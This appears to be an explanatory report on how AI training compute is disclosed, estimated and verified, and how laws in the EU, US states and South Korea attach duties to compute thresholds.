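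Faulty memory could explain some of the mismatches, since authors were recalling projects that might be two years old, but it doesn't explain the 65 to 21 split, because random errors should go in each direction about equally often. It is harder to rule out that the two numbers mean different things. The survey asked for the "Number of GPUs that I used in this paper". Someone who ran four jobs at once on eight GPUs each might answer 32, while the paper correctly says that each run used eight. The wording could also have led some first authors to give lower answers by leaving out machines that their co-authors had used.

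The comparison also shows only how often the numbers differed, not by how much. An author who left out two GPUs used for an afternoon counts the same as one who left out months of cluster use. GPU-hours would have been more informative. Authors supplied them for 281 papers, but GPT-4o mini apparently found them in only 32 of the PDFs.

Nor were the respondents a random sample. Hao and colleagues recruited them through university mailing lists and social media, with a $20 gift card for each respondent and a limit of five responses per person. Of the 312 papers, 190 came from outside the main collection. GPT-4o mini found a GPU count in 37% of the surveyed papers, more than twice the rate in the main collection, so these authors had been unusually open in print. It is unclear whether less open authors would have understated their GPUs more often. (The paper also counts 267 academic and 36 industry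 first authors, a total of 303, which matches neither the number of people nor the number of papers.)

The 46% figure is therefore good evidence that a stated GPU count often leaves something out, but a poor estimate of how often this happens across the field.

### Compute and acceptance

CVPR's 2026 form covered both accepted and rejected papers, so its data can show whether compute correlates with acceptance. An attendee, mlhonk, wrote that the main finding was that acceptance "correlated strongly with a higher GPU count". That account covers the highlights presented in June, not the full report CVPR promised for after the conference.

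mlhonk gives no figure for the correlation, and "strongly" could mean that it was large or only that it was statistically clear. With 16,092 submissions, even a correlation of 0.02 would pass the usual test of significance, though it would make almost no practical difference to an author's chances.

Reviewers didn't see the forms, but they could see the experiments in the paper and often a description of the hardware. mlhonk's explanation is that a team with more GPUs can run more experiments and is more likely to find something that works. This is plausible, and it is the best-of-many effect described earlier. The results in some of the extra accepted papers could therefore come from more attempts rather than better ideas.

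Machine Heart's *ResNet and YOLO Win Time-Tested Awards at CVPR 2026* (2026) gives averages of four GPUs per researcher and 40 GB of memory per project, so the typical submission did not use a large cluster. The GPU figure is probably a median, because a few large clusters would pull a mean far higher. Among the accepted papers that Hao and colleagues studied, the median was also four GPUs, while the mean was 46.

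Hao and colleagues' data can't support the claim in their introduction that greater GPU access goes with higher acceptance rates at eight conferences, because they had rejected papers from only one of the eight, ICLR. Rejected ICLR papers had fewer GPUs, less total chip speed and fewer authors on average, but the distributions for accepted and rejected papers were "very similar". The sample is also small. If the 628 rejected and withdrawn papers disclosed GPU counts at the overall rate, only about 100 reported one.

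Removing duplicates may also have widened the difference. The 123 duplicates were papers rejected by or withdrawn from ICLR that another conference in the collection later accepted. Without them, the rejected group contains fewer good papers that were unlucky the first time. Hao and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2022, in which review scores mainly followed how novel and clear reviewers found the paper.

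An older dataset, the responses to the language-processing checklist, covers rejected papers but shows only whether authors reported items such as running time, not how much compute they used. Magnusson and colleagues studied the responses in 2023 and found that acceptance rates rose with the number of "yes" answers. Careful authors probably report more and also write better papers, so this doesn't mean that filling in a checklist helps a paper get accepted. Authors promised to release their code for only 46% of submissions, but reviewers rated the reproducibility of those papers 8% higher, the largest difference for any item.

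### Compute and citations

Hao and colleagues found a modest correlation between GPU counts and citations, and a stronger one when they measured compute by total chip speed. They compared institutions' averages, which a single paper can distort. The papers they collected had a mean of 40 citations but a median of eight, and institutions averaged about eight papers each. One paper with 2,000 citations would add 250 to the average of an institution with eight papers. They write in their discussion that more GPUs do not "inherently lead to higher research impact", but in their conclusion that greater GPU power makes publication in top venues more likely. The evidence is too weak to establish either claim.

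The language-processing study has more data and compares individual papers. For each one, the researchers multiplied the number of GPUs by the chip's peak speed, using the largest set-up the paper describes. They call the result capability, which does not measure how much compute the project used. A project that used eight A100s for an hour scores eight times as high as one that used a single A100 for a month, although the second used 90 times as many GPU-hours.

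Between 2020 and 2023, the 20% of papers with the highest GPU capability in each year had 84% to 90% of all reported capability, but only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. This gap is partly a result of how the researchers sorted the papers, since any group chosen for having the most GPUs will have a large share of them. These papers did moderately better than the 20% of citations they would have received if capability made no difference.

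Individual papers show the same moderate advantage. The most-cited tenth of papers for each conference and year included 14.5% of the high-capability papers and 9.1% of the rest. But more than 70% of the most-cited papers were outside the high-capability group.

The researchers then compared papers on the same topic from the same year, with further adjustments. Papers with ten times the capability ranked 3.5 percentage points higher in citations, roughly the difference between the middle of the field and just above it. Adding capability to their statistical model explained only another 0.4% of the variation in rank. With a different citation measure, which ranks papers against a broader field, the association was smaller and might have been due to chance. The number of GPUs predicted citations more consistently than the age of the chips did, and it also predicted awards.

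The study's title, that more compute does not ensure impact, is therefore correct, but few people would have claimed otherwise. The results fit a small or moderate benefit from compute. They may also understate it, because peak speed is a poor measure of the compute a project used, and errors of that kind usually make a real relationship look weaker. Comparing papers within a topic also leaves out any citations a lab could gain by using its extra GPUs to move into a popular subject that others can't afford. Reported capability did differ by topic, and was higher in areas such as agents, code models and language modelling than in areas such as syntax and sentiment analysis.

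### Why the correlations don't show cause

None of these studies randomly assigned extra compute to researchers, so other differences between labs could explain the correlations. A lab with many GPUs often also has experienced engineers, private data and a well-known name, any of which might have mattered more than the GPUs. Four of the five papers that Machine Heart lists as winners or runners-up for CVPR's best-paper and best-student-paper awards had authors at Google DeepMind, Meta, NVIDIA or Microsoft.

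Citations can also lead to more compute. A group whose earlier papers drew many citations finds it easier to win grants and buy GPUs, and its reputation may attract readers to its next paper.

A less obvious problem is that the language-processing study includes only accepted papers. Suppose reviewers accept a paper if it has either a clever idea or very large experiments. The accepted papers with small experiments must then have clever ideas, which also attract citations. Compute would appear to make little difference to citations among accepted papers, even if it had helped many of those with large experiments get accepted.

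### What selective disclosure does to the results

All these analyses rely on papers whose authors disclosed something, and those papers may differ from the rest. In an invented example, 100 papers used large machines and 100 used small ones, and 20 in each group became highly cited, so compute made no difference. Authors named their hardware in only five of the 20 highly cited large-machine papers, because most of those came from companies that keep such details private. In every other category, half did. A researcher who counted only the disclosed papers would find that 5 of 45 large-machine papers were highly cited (11%), compared with 10 of 50 small-machine papers (20%), so using a large machine would seem to roughly halve a paper's chance of being highly cited.

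The bias could as easily go in the other direction, for example if researchers who used only a single GPU don't bother to mention it. Nobody can work out which effect is larger, because there are no figures for the papers that don't disclose their compute.

The language-processing researchers checked for this problem and found that, once they knew a paper's year, conference and topic, knowing the type of institution behind it barely helped them predict whether it disclosed its hardware. This makes it less likely that differences between companies and universities come only from differences in who reports. It doesn't rule out that authors with unusually large or small amounts of hardware are more likely to omit it, because the amounts in those papers are unknown.

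Changes over time are uncertain for the same reason. In the language-processing papers, median capability rose from about 91 × 10^12 FLOP/s in 2020 to 1,248 × 10^12 in 2025 (the peak speed of four A100s). Newer chips account for much of the increase. But the share of papers with usable figures more than tripled over the same period, so the 2025 median is based on a much broader group of authors than the 2020 one.

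CVPR's compulsory hardware section avoids part of the problem, though authors could still decline to give figures. If many authors listed every GPU in their cluster instead of only the ones they used, the correlation between reported hardware and acceptance may only show that large, well-funded labs get more papers accepted.

Development compute would best test mlhonk's explanation, which is that more attempts produce more successes. The GPU counts in published papers can't measure it. CVPR asked for development compute hours, but in an optional section, and the teams that filled it in may have kept better records than most or had less to hide.

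## What do frontier developers disclose, and can the figures be checked?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, mostly keep the training compute of those models secret. Outsiders estimate it, but their figures can be off by a factor of several. In December 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders can check a figure if the developer publishes enough detail or gives them access to its records. Methods that would require less trust in the developer are still proposals.

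### How developers stopped publishing

In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI gave the model's size (175 billion parameters), the amount of training text (300 billion tokens) and the training compute (3.14 × 10^23 FLOP). Readers could check the third figure against the other two, since 6 × parameters × tokens comes to 3.15 × 10^23.

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. Google published the size and training compute of its PaLM model in 2022 but withheld both for PaLM 2 in May 2023.

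Secrecy is now normal among frontier developers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training compute is among the subjects on which companies disclose least. The fall is partly due to changes in the test, which has new indicators and covers Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their own models, and the Index team wrote the reports for six that did not, including Anthropic and DeepSeek.

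Some developers have also published less about their models in general, or published information late. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* gives two examples. Meta did not release a technical report for Llama 4, and Google released its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers asked whether it had kept its public commitments.

Several developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, disclose far more. DeepSeek reported the GPU-hours for V3's final run, and the Allen Institute for AI reported them for Olmo 3's development as well as its final runs. Disclosing compute reveals less new information about these models, because anyone with the weights can already count the parameters.

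### How outsiders estimate the missing figures

One way to estimate a closed model's compute is to guess its parameters and training tokens and apply the usual rule. Estimators often infer the number of parameters from the price and speed of the model's answers, since a larger model costs more to run. An error in that number tends to cause a similar error in the estimate of training data, because developers who want the best model for a given amount of compute usually increase the two together. An estimator who makes the number of parameters 50% too large will probably make the data 50% too large as well, which makes the compute estimate 125% too high.

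Estimators can also calculate training compute from the hardware and the training time. Applying this method to the ranges of chip count and training time behind Epoch AI's cost estimate for GPT-4.5 gives between 9 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^26 FLOP, if the chips were H100s doing 16-bit arithmetic at 30% to 50% utilisation. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the range shows that a rough chip count and duration give only an imprecise estimate.

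A company's total compute is easier to estimate, but the total doesn't show how much went into any one model. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how to estimate the capacity that five frontier developers use, whether owned or rented. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, that would pay for about 70 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. Much of the money went to serving customers and to experiments, so the total is consistent with a final training run of almost any size.

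If nothing is known about the model or the hardware, an estimator can plot the benchmark scores of other models against their known compute, then read off the compute that would usually produce the new model's score. This assumes that the new model's developer was about as efficient as the others. If the developer had better algorithms, the estimate will be too high.

Reinforcement learning makes it even harder to estimate training compute from capability scores. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a language model to predict text, and pretraining loss measures its remaining error. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Someone who had only the scores would probably have inferred successively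 larger pretraining runs. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, but the scores don't show how much.

Careful estimators publish a range, as Epoch AI does for the cost of the compute behind Hailuo 02, a video model from MiniMax. Its 90% interval is $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. The median is about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute spending for 2025. Epoch AI considers this share reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7% of the company's revenue that year, but revenue is only a loose guide to training spending.

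### An estimate revised after a disclosure

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this mainly to better algorithms. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same point on social media that day. He added that many of the models had used far less compute, according to Machine Heart's *In a Rare Move, Anthropic Publishes Its Loss Curves* (2026). A LessWrong user reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that Anthropic had confirmed the figure includes reinforcement learning.

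Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes on LessWrong, replied to that post by revising his figures for the Opus 4 series of Claude models.

| | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Arithmetic | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chips | Equivalent of 50,000 H100s | Equivalent of 25,000 H100s |
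| Training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

The revised total is about a quarter of the first. Half of the reduction comes from the lower ratio of tokens to parameters and half from the smaller model, which reduces the total both directly and by reducing the number of tokens.

Nesov also had to lower his assumed utilisation of the chips serving customers, from 60–70% to about 40%. He had chosen the original model size partly to fit Anthropic's prices and a plausible profit margin. A smaller model would be cheaper to run, so the same margin implied that the chips were less efficient than he had thought.

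The hardware method gives a similar result. At 40% utilisation, both the first run and the revised one would take 85 to 90 days, because the revision halves both the number of chips and the speed of each. This agreement is weak evidence for the new estimate, since Nesov chose both sets of inputs to fit together, and the first estimate was just as consistent even though it was apparently four times too high.

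Even qualified with "apparently", the claim depends on which models Anthropic meant, and Anthropic did not name any. It said "most", so several models could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models probably did, and suggests 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the first Fable 5.

Anthropic had previously corrected Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, when he described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model of the 10^26 FLOP class. The company told him that it was not, and that training had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $30 million would buy about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of Mollick's figure.

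### What the correction means for databases

Averaging over many models reduces random errors, but not errors that mostly go in one direction. If estimates for Claude models are usually too high, a database built on them will overstate Anthropic's compute no matter how many models it includes.

Errors in compute estimates distort the trend only if their relative size has changed over time. If every estimate were three times too high, the growth rate would still be correct. If estimators have not accounted for recent gains in efficiency, they will have overestimated compute most for the newest models, and it will seem to have grown faster than it did.

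Such an error can also distort research that uses the data. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, an analysis on LessWrong, combined Epoch AI's estimates with measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete, and found that ten times as much compute went with tasks about five times as long. If the later model in such a comparison had used only a quarter of the estimated compute, the fivefold gain would have come with 2.5 times as much compute, not ten times.

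Anthropic's statement gives a ceiling for a group of unnamed models, so it can't be used to correct individual database entries. A database could mark the likely members of that group as probably under 10^26 FLOP and widen the ranges on their estimates, but replacing one precise guess with another would not help much. The database should also record how each estimate was made, so that users can exclude those based on benchmark scores.

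The correction also doesn't show that estimates for other companies are too high. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their data, according to ITHome's *Anthropic Says Most Claude Models This Year Used Under 10^26 FLOPs* (2026). If Anthropic is right, an estimator who assumed average efficiency would overestimate Anthropic's compute, but their estimates for other companies could be about right or too low.

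Anthropic has a commercial reason to present itself as efficient, and few outsiders have seen the underlying data. But the company has asked for the compute thresholds in AI laws to be lowered tenfold, and McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most developers. A company trying to escape regulation by understating its compute would be unlikely to ask for that.

### Why developers keep the figures secret

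The main reason is competition. McCandlish acknowledged that even the limited disclosure in December hurt the company competitively, but thought the subject had become too important to stay silent about.

A compute figure can help rivals because it reveals how efficient a developer is. Suppose a company spends 3 × 10^26 FLOP on a model and learns that a competitor reached the same scores with 7 × 10^25. The company now knows that a roughly fourfold saving is possible and worth looking for, though not how the competitor achieved it. If the competitor has also published its pretraining loss, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in late 2026, the company can tell more precisely whether the saving came from pretraining or from later stages.

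Developers also give security as a reason for not disclosing more. Information that helps a commercial rival could also help a hostile government or a careless developer, and OpenAI cited both safety and competition when it withheld the details of GPT-4. This argument is stronger for descriptions of training methods than for a single compute total, because a reader can't learn how to build the model from the total.

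Publishing rounded figures, a common suggestion, would do little to protect the company in the example unless the rounding were very coarse. The Transparency Index asks for only one significant figure, and 3 × 10^26 and 7 × 10^25 are already rounded that far. To hide a fourfold difference, developers would have to use wide bands, such as 10^25 to 10^26, which would reveal less to rivals but also be less useful to researchers measuring trends. Publishing the exact figure after a year or two might be a better compromise, because efficiency gains lose much of their commercial value once competitors have caught up.

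Developers could also report exact figures confidentially to a regulator. This would largely answer the objection that disclosure helps competitors, provided the regulator could keep the data secure. But the public would have to trust the regulator, and independent researchers would still have only estimates.

### How a figure can be checked

| Check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Comparing the operation count with the hardware time | In use where developers publish both |
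| Inspecting training logs | Logs exist, but frontier developers keep them private |
| Comparing the figure with a cloud provider's records | Records exist; using them for verification is a proposal |
| Outside evaluators inside the company | In use at Anthropic; OpenAI has also committed to it |
| Audited logs of all the company's computation | Proposed |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Proposed |

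DeepSeek-V3 shows how the first check works. DeepSeek reports 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The 2.788 million GPU-hours it reports could have produced at most 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, so the implied utilisation is 33%. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which has a higher peak, and utilisation measured against that peak would be about 17%. Both rates are plausible, so the reported figures are consistent.

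Consistency between the figures protects well against honest mistakes, such as using the wrong peak speed, but less well against deception. A developer who wanted to hide half of a run could report half the tokens and half the hours. An open model's weights show how many parameters it has, but not how many tokens it was trained on.

Training logs are harder to fake. They record the loss, speed and hardware use at each step, along with crashes and restarts, and anyone inventing a log would have to keep all of these consistent over months of entries. An evaluator can also compare the log with saved copies of the model and with records from the software that assigned the chips.

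METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has had this kind of access. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, conducted about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data that included training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They were studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, not auditing its compute figures, but their access shows that a developer can let outsiders examine the data without publishing it.

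METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers still learned little about the data itself. Anthropic said it did this to keep rival developers from using confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This arrangement could work well for a compute figure, because an evaluator needs to publish only whether the developer's statement was accurate.

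Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would monitor measures such as how Anthropic allocates its compute. According to Machine Heart, OpenAI has made a similar commitment.

Cloud providers could check a developer's figure independently, because they know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that providers could verify compute use without disclosing proprietary details. A provider could confirm, for example, that a customer had rented enough chips for the declared run, but would find it harder to tell how much of that time went to training and how much to inference. The check is less independent when the developer owns the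 chips, as Google does.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log everything it runs. Each entry would give the kind of work, the user, the chip type, the GPU-hours, and the model and data involved. The company would publish a summary, such as the share of compute it used to make models more capable, and auditors would test the records behind it. Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version is robust enough, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel their work. They estimate that further measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. That would be far smaller than the error in outside estimates of single models, but nobody has yet tested the full system on a frontier developer.

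A proof of training would test whether a declared run produced a given model. Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme in 2023 in which the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records a digital fingerprint of each one, so that it can't alter them later without being detected. A verifier then picks a few stretches at random, repeats the training from one saved copy and checks whether the result matches the next. A developer who had invented the run would not know in advance which stretches would be checked.

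Rerunning even 1% of a 7 × 10^25 FLOP run would take about 490,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, which would cost about $1 million at $2 per H100-hour. The results would also differ slightly if the verifier's chips added numbers in a different order. The verifier would therefore have to allow small mismatches, but keep the allowance too small for a dishonest developer to exploit.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include reporting of compute use, four include cryptographic proofs of training, and three include rerunning declared workloads.

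All these methods work best on runs the developer declares. A valid proof cannot show that the developer didn't also use other chips, for example to train an earlier model whose answers it then used as training data. Inspectors would need a complete list of the developer's chips to rule that out. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but has located the data centres for only 15% of the total. Its search covered only large sites and public sources, so governments could probably find more. Satellites can reliably detect sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s. A site of that size could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month and a run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten months.

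## Which laws attach duties to training compute, and what must be reported?

The European Union requires developers to report training compute to regulators, but none of the main AI laws requires them to publish it. California and New York use compute to decide which developers their laws cover, then require safety documents and incident reports from those developers instead of a FLOP figure. Under all of these laws, developers calculate their own compute.

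| Rule | Who reports | Is the compute figure required? | To whom | When | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (usually above 10^23 FLOP) | Providers, except of some open-source models | Yes, in technical documentation | The Commission's AI Office, on request | From release, with updates | No |
| EU AI Act, models above 10^25 FLOP | Providers | Yes, to two significant figures | European Commission | Within two weeks of knowing, often before training | No |
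| California SB 53, models above 10^26 FLOP | Developers, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | No | The public; the state's emergency services office for incidents | At release and after incidents | Safety documents only |
| New York RAISE Act, models above 10^26 FLOP (from January 2027) | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | No | The public; a state office for incidents | At release and after incidents | Safety documents only |
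| South Korea's AI Framework Act, models from 10^26 FLOP | Developers | The Act does not ask for it | Ministry of Science and ICT | After taking safety measures | No |

### The thresholds in GPU-hours

An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. The table uses this rate to convert the legal thresholds and the 10^22 FLOP threshold that the European Commission first considered.

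| Training compute | H100-hours | Rent at $2 per hour | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 7,000 | $14,000 | 37 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | $140,000 | 1 year |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | $14 million | 100 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | $140 million | 1,000 years |

In an earlier Q&A, the European Commission put the cost of a 10^25 FLOP model in the same range, the tens of millions.

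Most academic projects are far below even the lowest threshold. The median paper that Hao and colleagues studied used four GPUs, and four H100s would need two years of continuous use to reach 10^23 FLOP. The larger brain-scan model that Ye and colleagues selected used about one fifty-thousandth of that. The agent-training project of He and colleagues used roughly 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which is close, but that total covers hundreds of runs, and the thresholds apply to individual models.

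A few non-profit developers exceed 10^23 FLOP. The final runs for the Olmo 3 models took 1.49 million GPU-hours. If those were H100-hours at 40% utilisation, the runs used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, a fifth of 10^25.

### The EU's 10^23 indicator

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The duties fall on the provider, the organisation that places the model on the EU market under its own name, wherever it is based. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model has no numerical threshold, so developers could not easily tell whether the Act covered them.

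Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A chess program or a model that only transcribes speech is outside the definition even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

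The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because it is typical for a model with about a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. Its eight unnamed examples range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. One has 600 million parameters but used 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model in the earlier worked example used 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, slightly below 10^23.

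Under Annex XI of the Act (European Union, 2024), providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes the computational resources used for training (for example, the number of FLOP), the training time and the energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the energy consumption can estimate it from the compute. The provider gives this documentation to the AI Office on request, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies that build products on the model receive separate documents, and the Commission's list of what those contain does not mention compute.

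Someone who modifies another developer's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, that threshold would be about 770,000 H100-hours, far more than ordinary academic fine-tuning uses.

### The EU's 10^25 threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market or public safety. Its provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

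The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 FLOP threshold or learning that it will. In the Commission's view, this often means giving notice before training starts, because providers plan large runs in advance and can estimate the total. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider has to keep tracking the compute. Suppose a company plans a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP and later decides to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. That would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the two weeks would start when the company decided to add it.

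The notification should give the compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider estimated it. The second digit adds little information, since the Commission accepts a 30% margin of error. A provider that reports 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP may have used between 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.0 × 10^25.

For this threshold, the Commission counts nearly all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The provider can leave out:

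- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work
- experiments that helped only by teaching the staff something
- the training of a larger model whose knowledge the new one absorbs
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the critic in PPO
- recomputation to save memory

Researchers dispute several of these exclusions. The count for the 10^23 indicator is narrower, covering only compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Whether recomputation is counted could determine whether a model falls above or below 10^23, as it would in the worked example.

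A provider can argue in its notification that the model is not among the most advanced despite its compute. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission will not exempt a highly capable model on the grounds that safeguards have made it safe. It can also designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

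### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for the first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

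The European Union amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, but left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. These articles contain the 10^25 FLOP presumption and the main duties for providers. The Commission can still move the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block within three months. The package gave the AI Office new powers to enter premises and copy records, but these are for enforcing the rules on AI systems (finished products), not for auditing a model's FLOP figure.

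No formal technical standard yet exists for counting training compute. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet asked the standards bodies to write any standards for general-purpose models. Providers can follow the European Commission's (2025) voluntary code of practice for the Annex XI documentation, and the annex to the guidelines for calculating compute.

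### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as the law firm Orrick explains in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The strictest duties apply only to what the law calls "large frontier developers", those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

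The law requires public safety frameworks, transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A framework describes how a large developer manages catastrophic risks. A transparency report accompanies each new frontier model and covers matters such as the model's intended uses, supported languages and restrictions. The listed disclosures don't include training compute. In principle, readers could infer from a required report that the model took more than 10^26 FLOP. But developers often publish similar documents for smaller models, so readers can't infer much from a report's existence.

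The state's previous attempt, SB 1047, would have imposed stricter duties. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. At $2 per H100-hour, a run of that size costs about $140 million, so the two conditions would have covered much the same models. Once the hourly price fell below about $1.40, a model could have passed the compute threshold and not been covered. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and computation. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as much narrower, with transparency as its main tool. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) state that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that additional legislation might then be needed.

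New York's RAISE Act uses the same 10^26 threshold and takes effect in January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, but they won't have to disclose their training compute.

The tenfold gap between the EU and American state thresholds affects existing models. Nesov's revised estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series was 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, Anthropic would have to report compute to the Commission for models that are too small to count as frontier models in California.

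### US federal rules

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the first American compute threshold. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports, including safety test results, from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, noted that no known model had passed the order's general threshold of 10^26 by the end of 2024, while about 20 appeared to have passed the EU's 10^25. The order's threshold was therefore meant for the next generation of models.

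In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly and required companies to declare any training runs they planned for the next six months that would exceed the threshold. The department never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Congress has not passed a replacement. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to a federal testing programme. It focuses on testing rather than on reporting compute.

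### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the largest models to identify and reduce risks throughout each model's life and to send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act left the compute threshold for these duties to a government decree, which set it at 10^26 FLOP.

China's main regulation on generative AI, in force since 2023, has no compute threshold and applies to services offered to the public, whatever the size of the model. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a 2024 draft law, written by a group of influential Chinese scholars, that would add duties for foundation models that reach "a certain level" of compute, parameters or use. The draft gives no number and is not a government bill.

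### Research exemptions

The AI Act does not apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A university could train a model using 10^24 FLOP, publish a paper about it and keep the weights private without having to report anything.

A developer's legal position is less clear if it releases the weights. Under the Act, a model offered free of charge still counts as placed on the market if it is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A university that gives away its weights may not meet that condition, but a spin-off company probably would. Either might still qualify for the open-source exemption, which removes the duty to keep technical documentation. To qualify, the developer must use a free and open licence, not monetise the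 model, and publish the weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A non-profit that releases open models, such as the Allen Institute for AI, may therefore have no legal duty to document its compute, even though it publishes more about its compute than most companies do.

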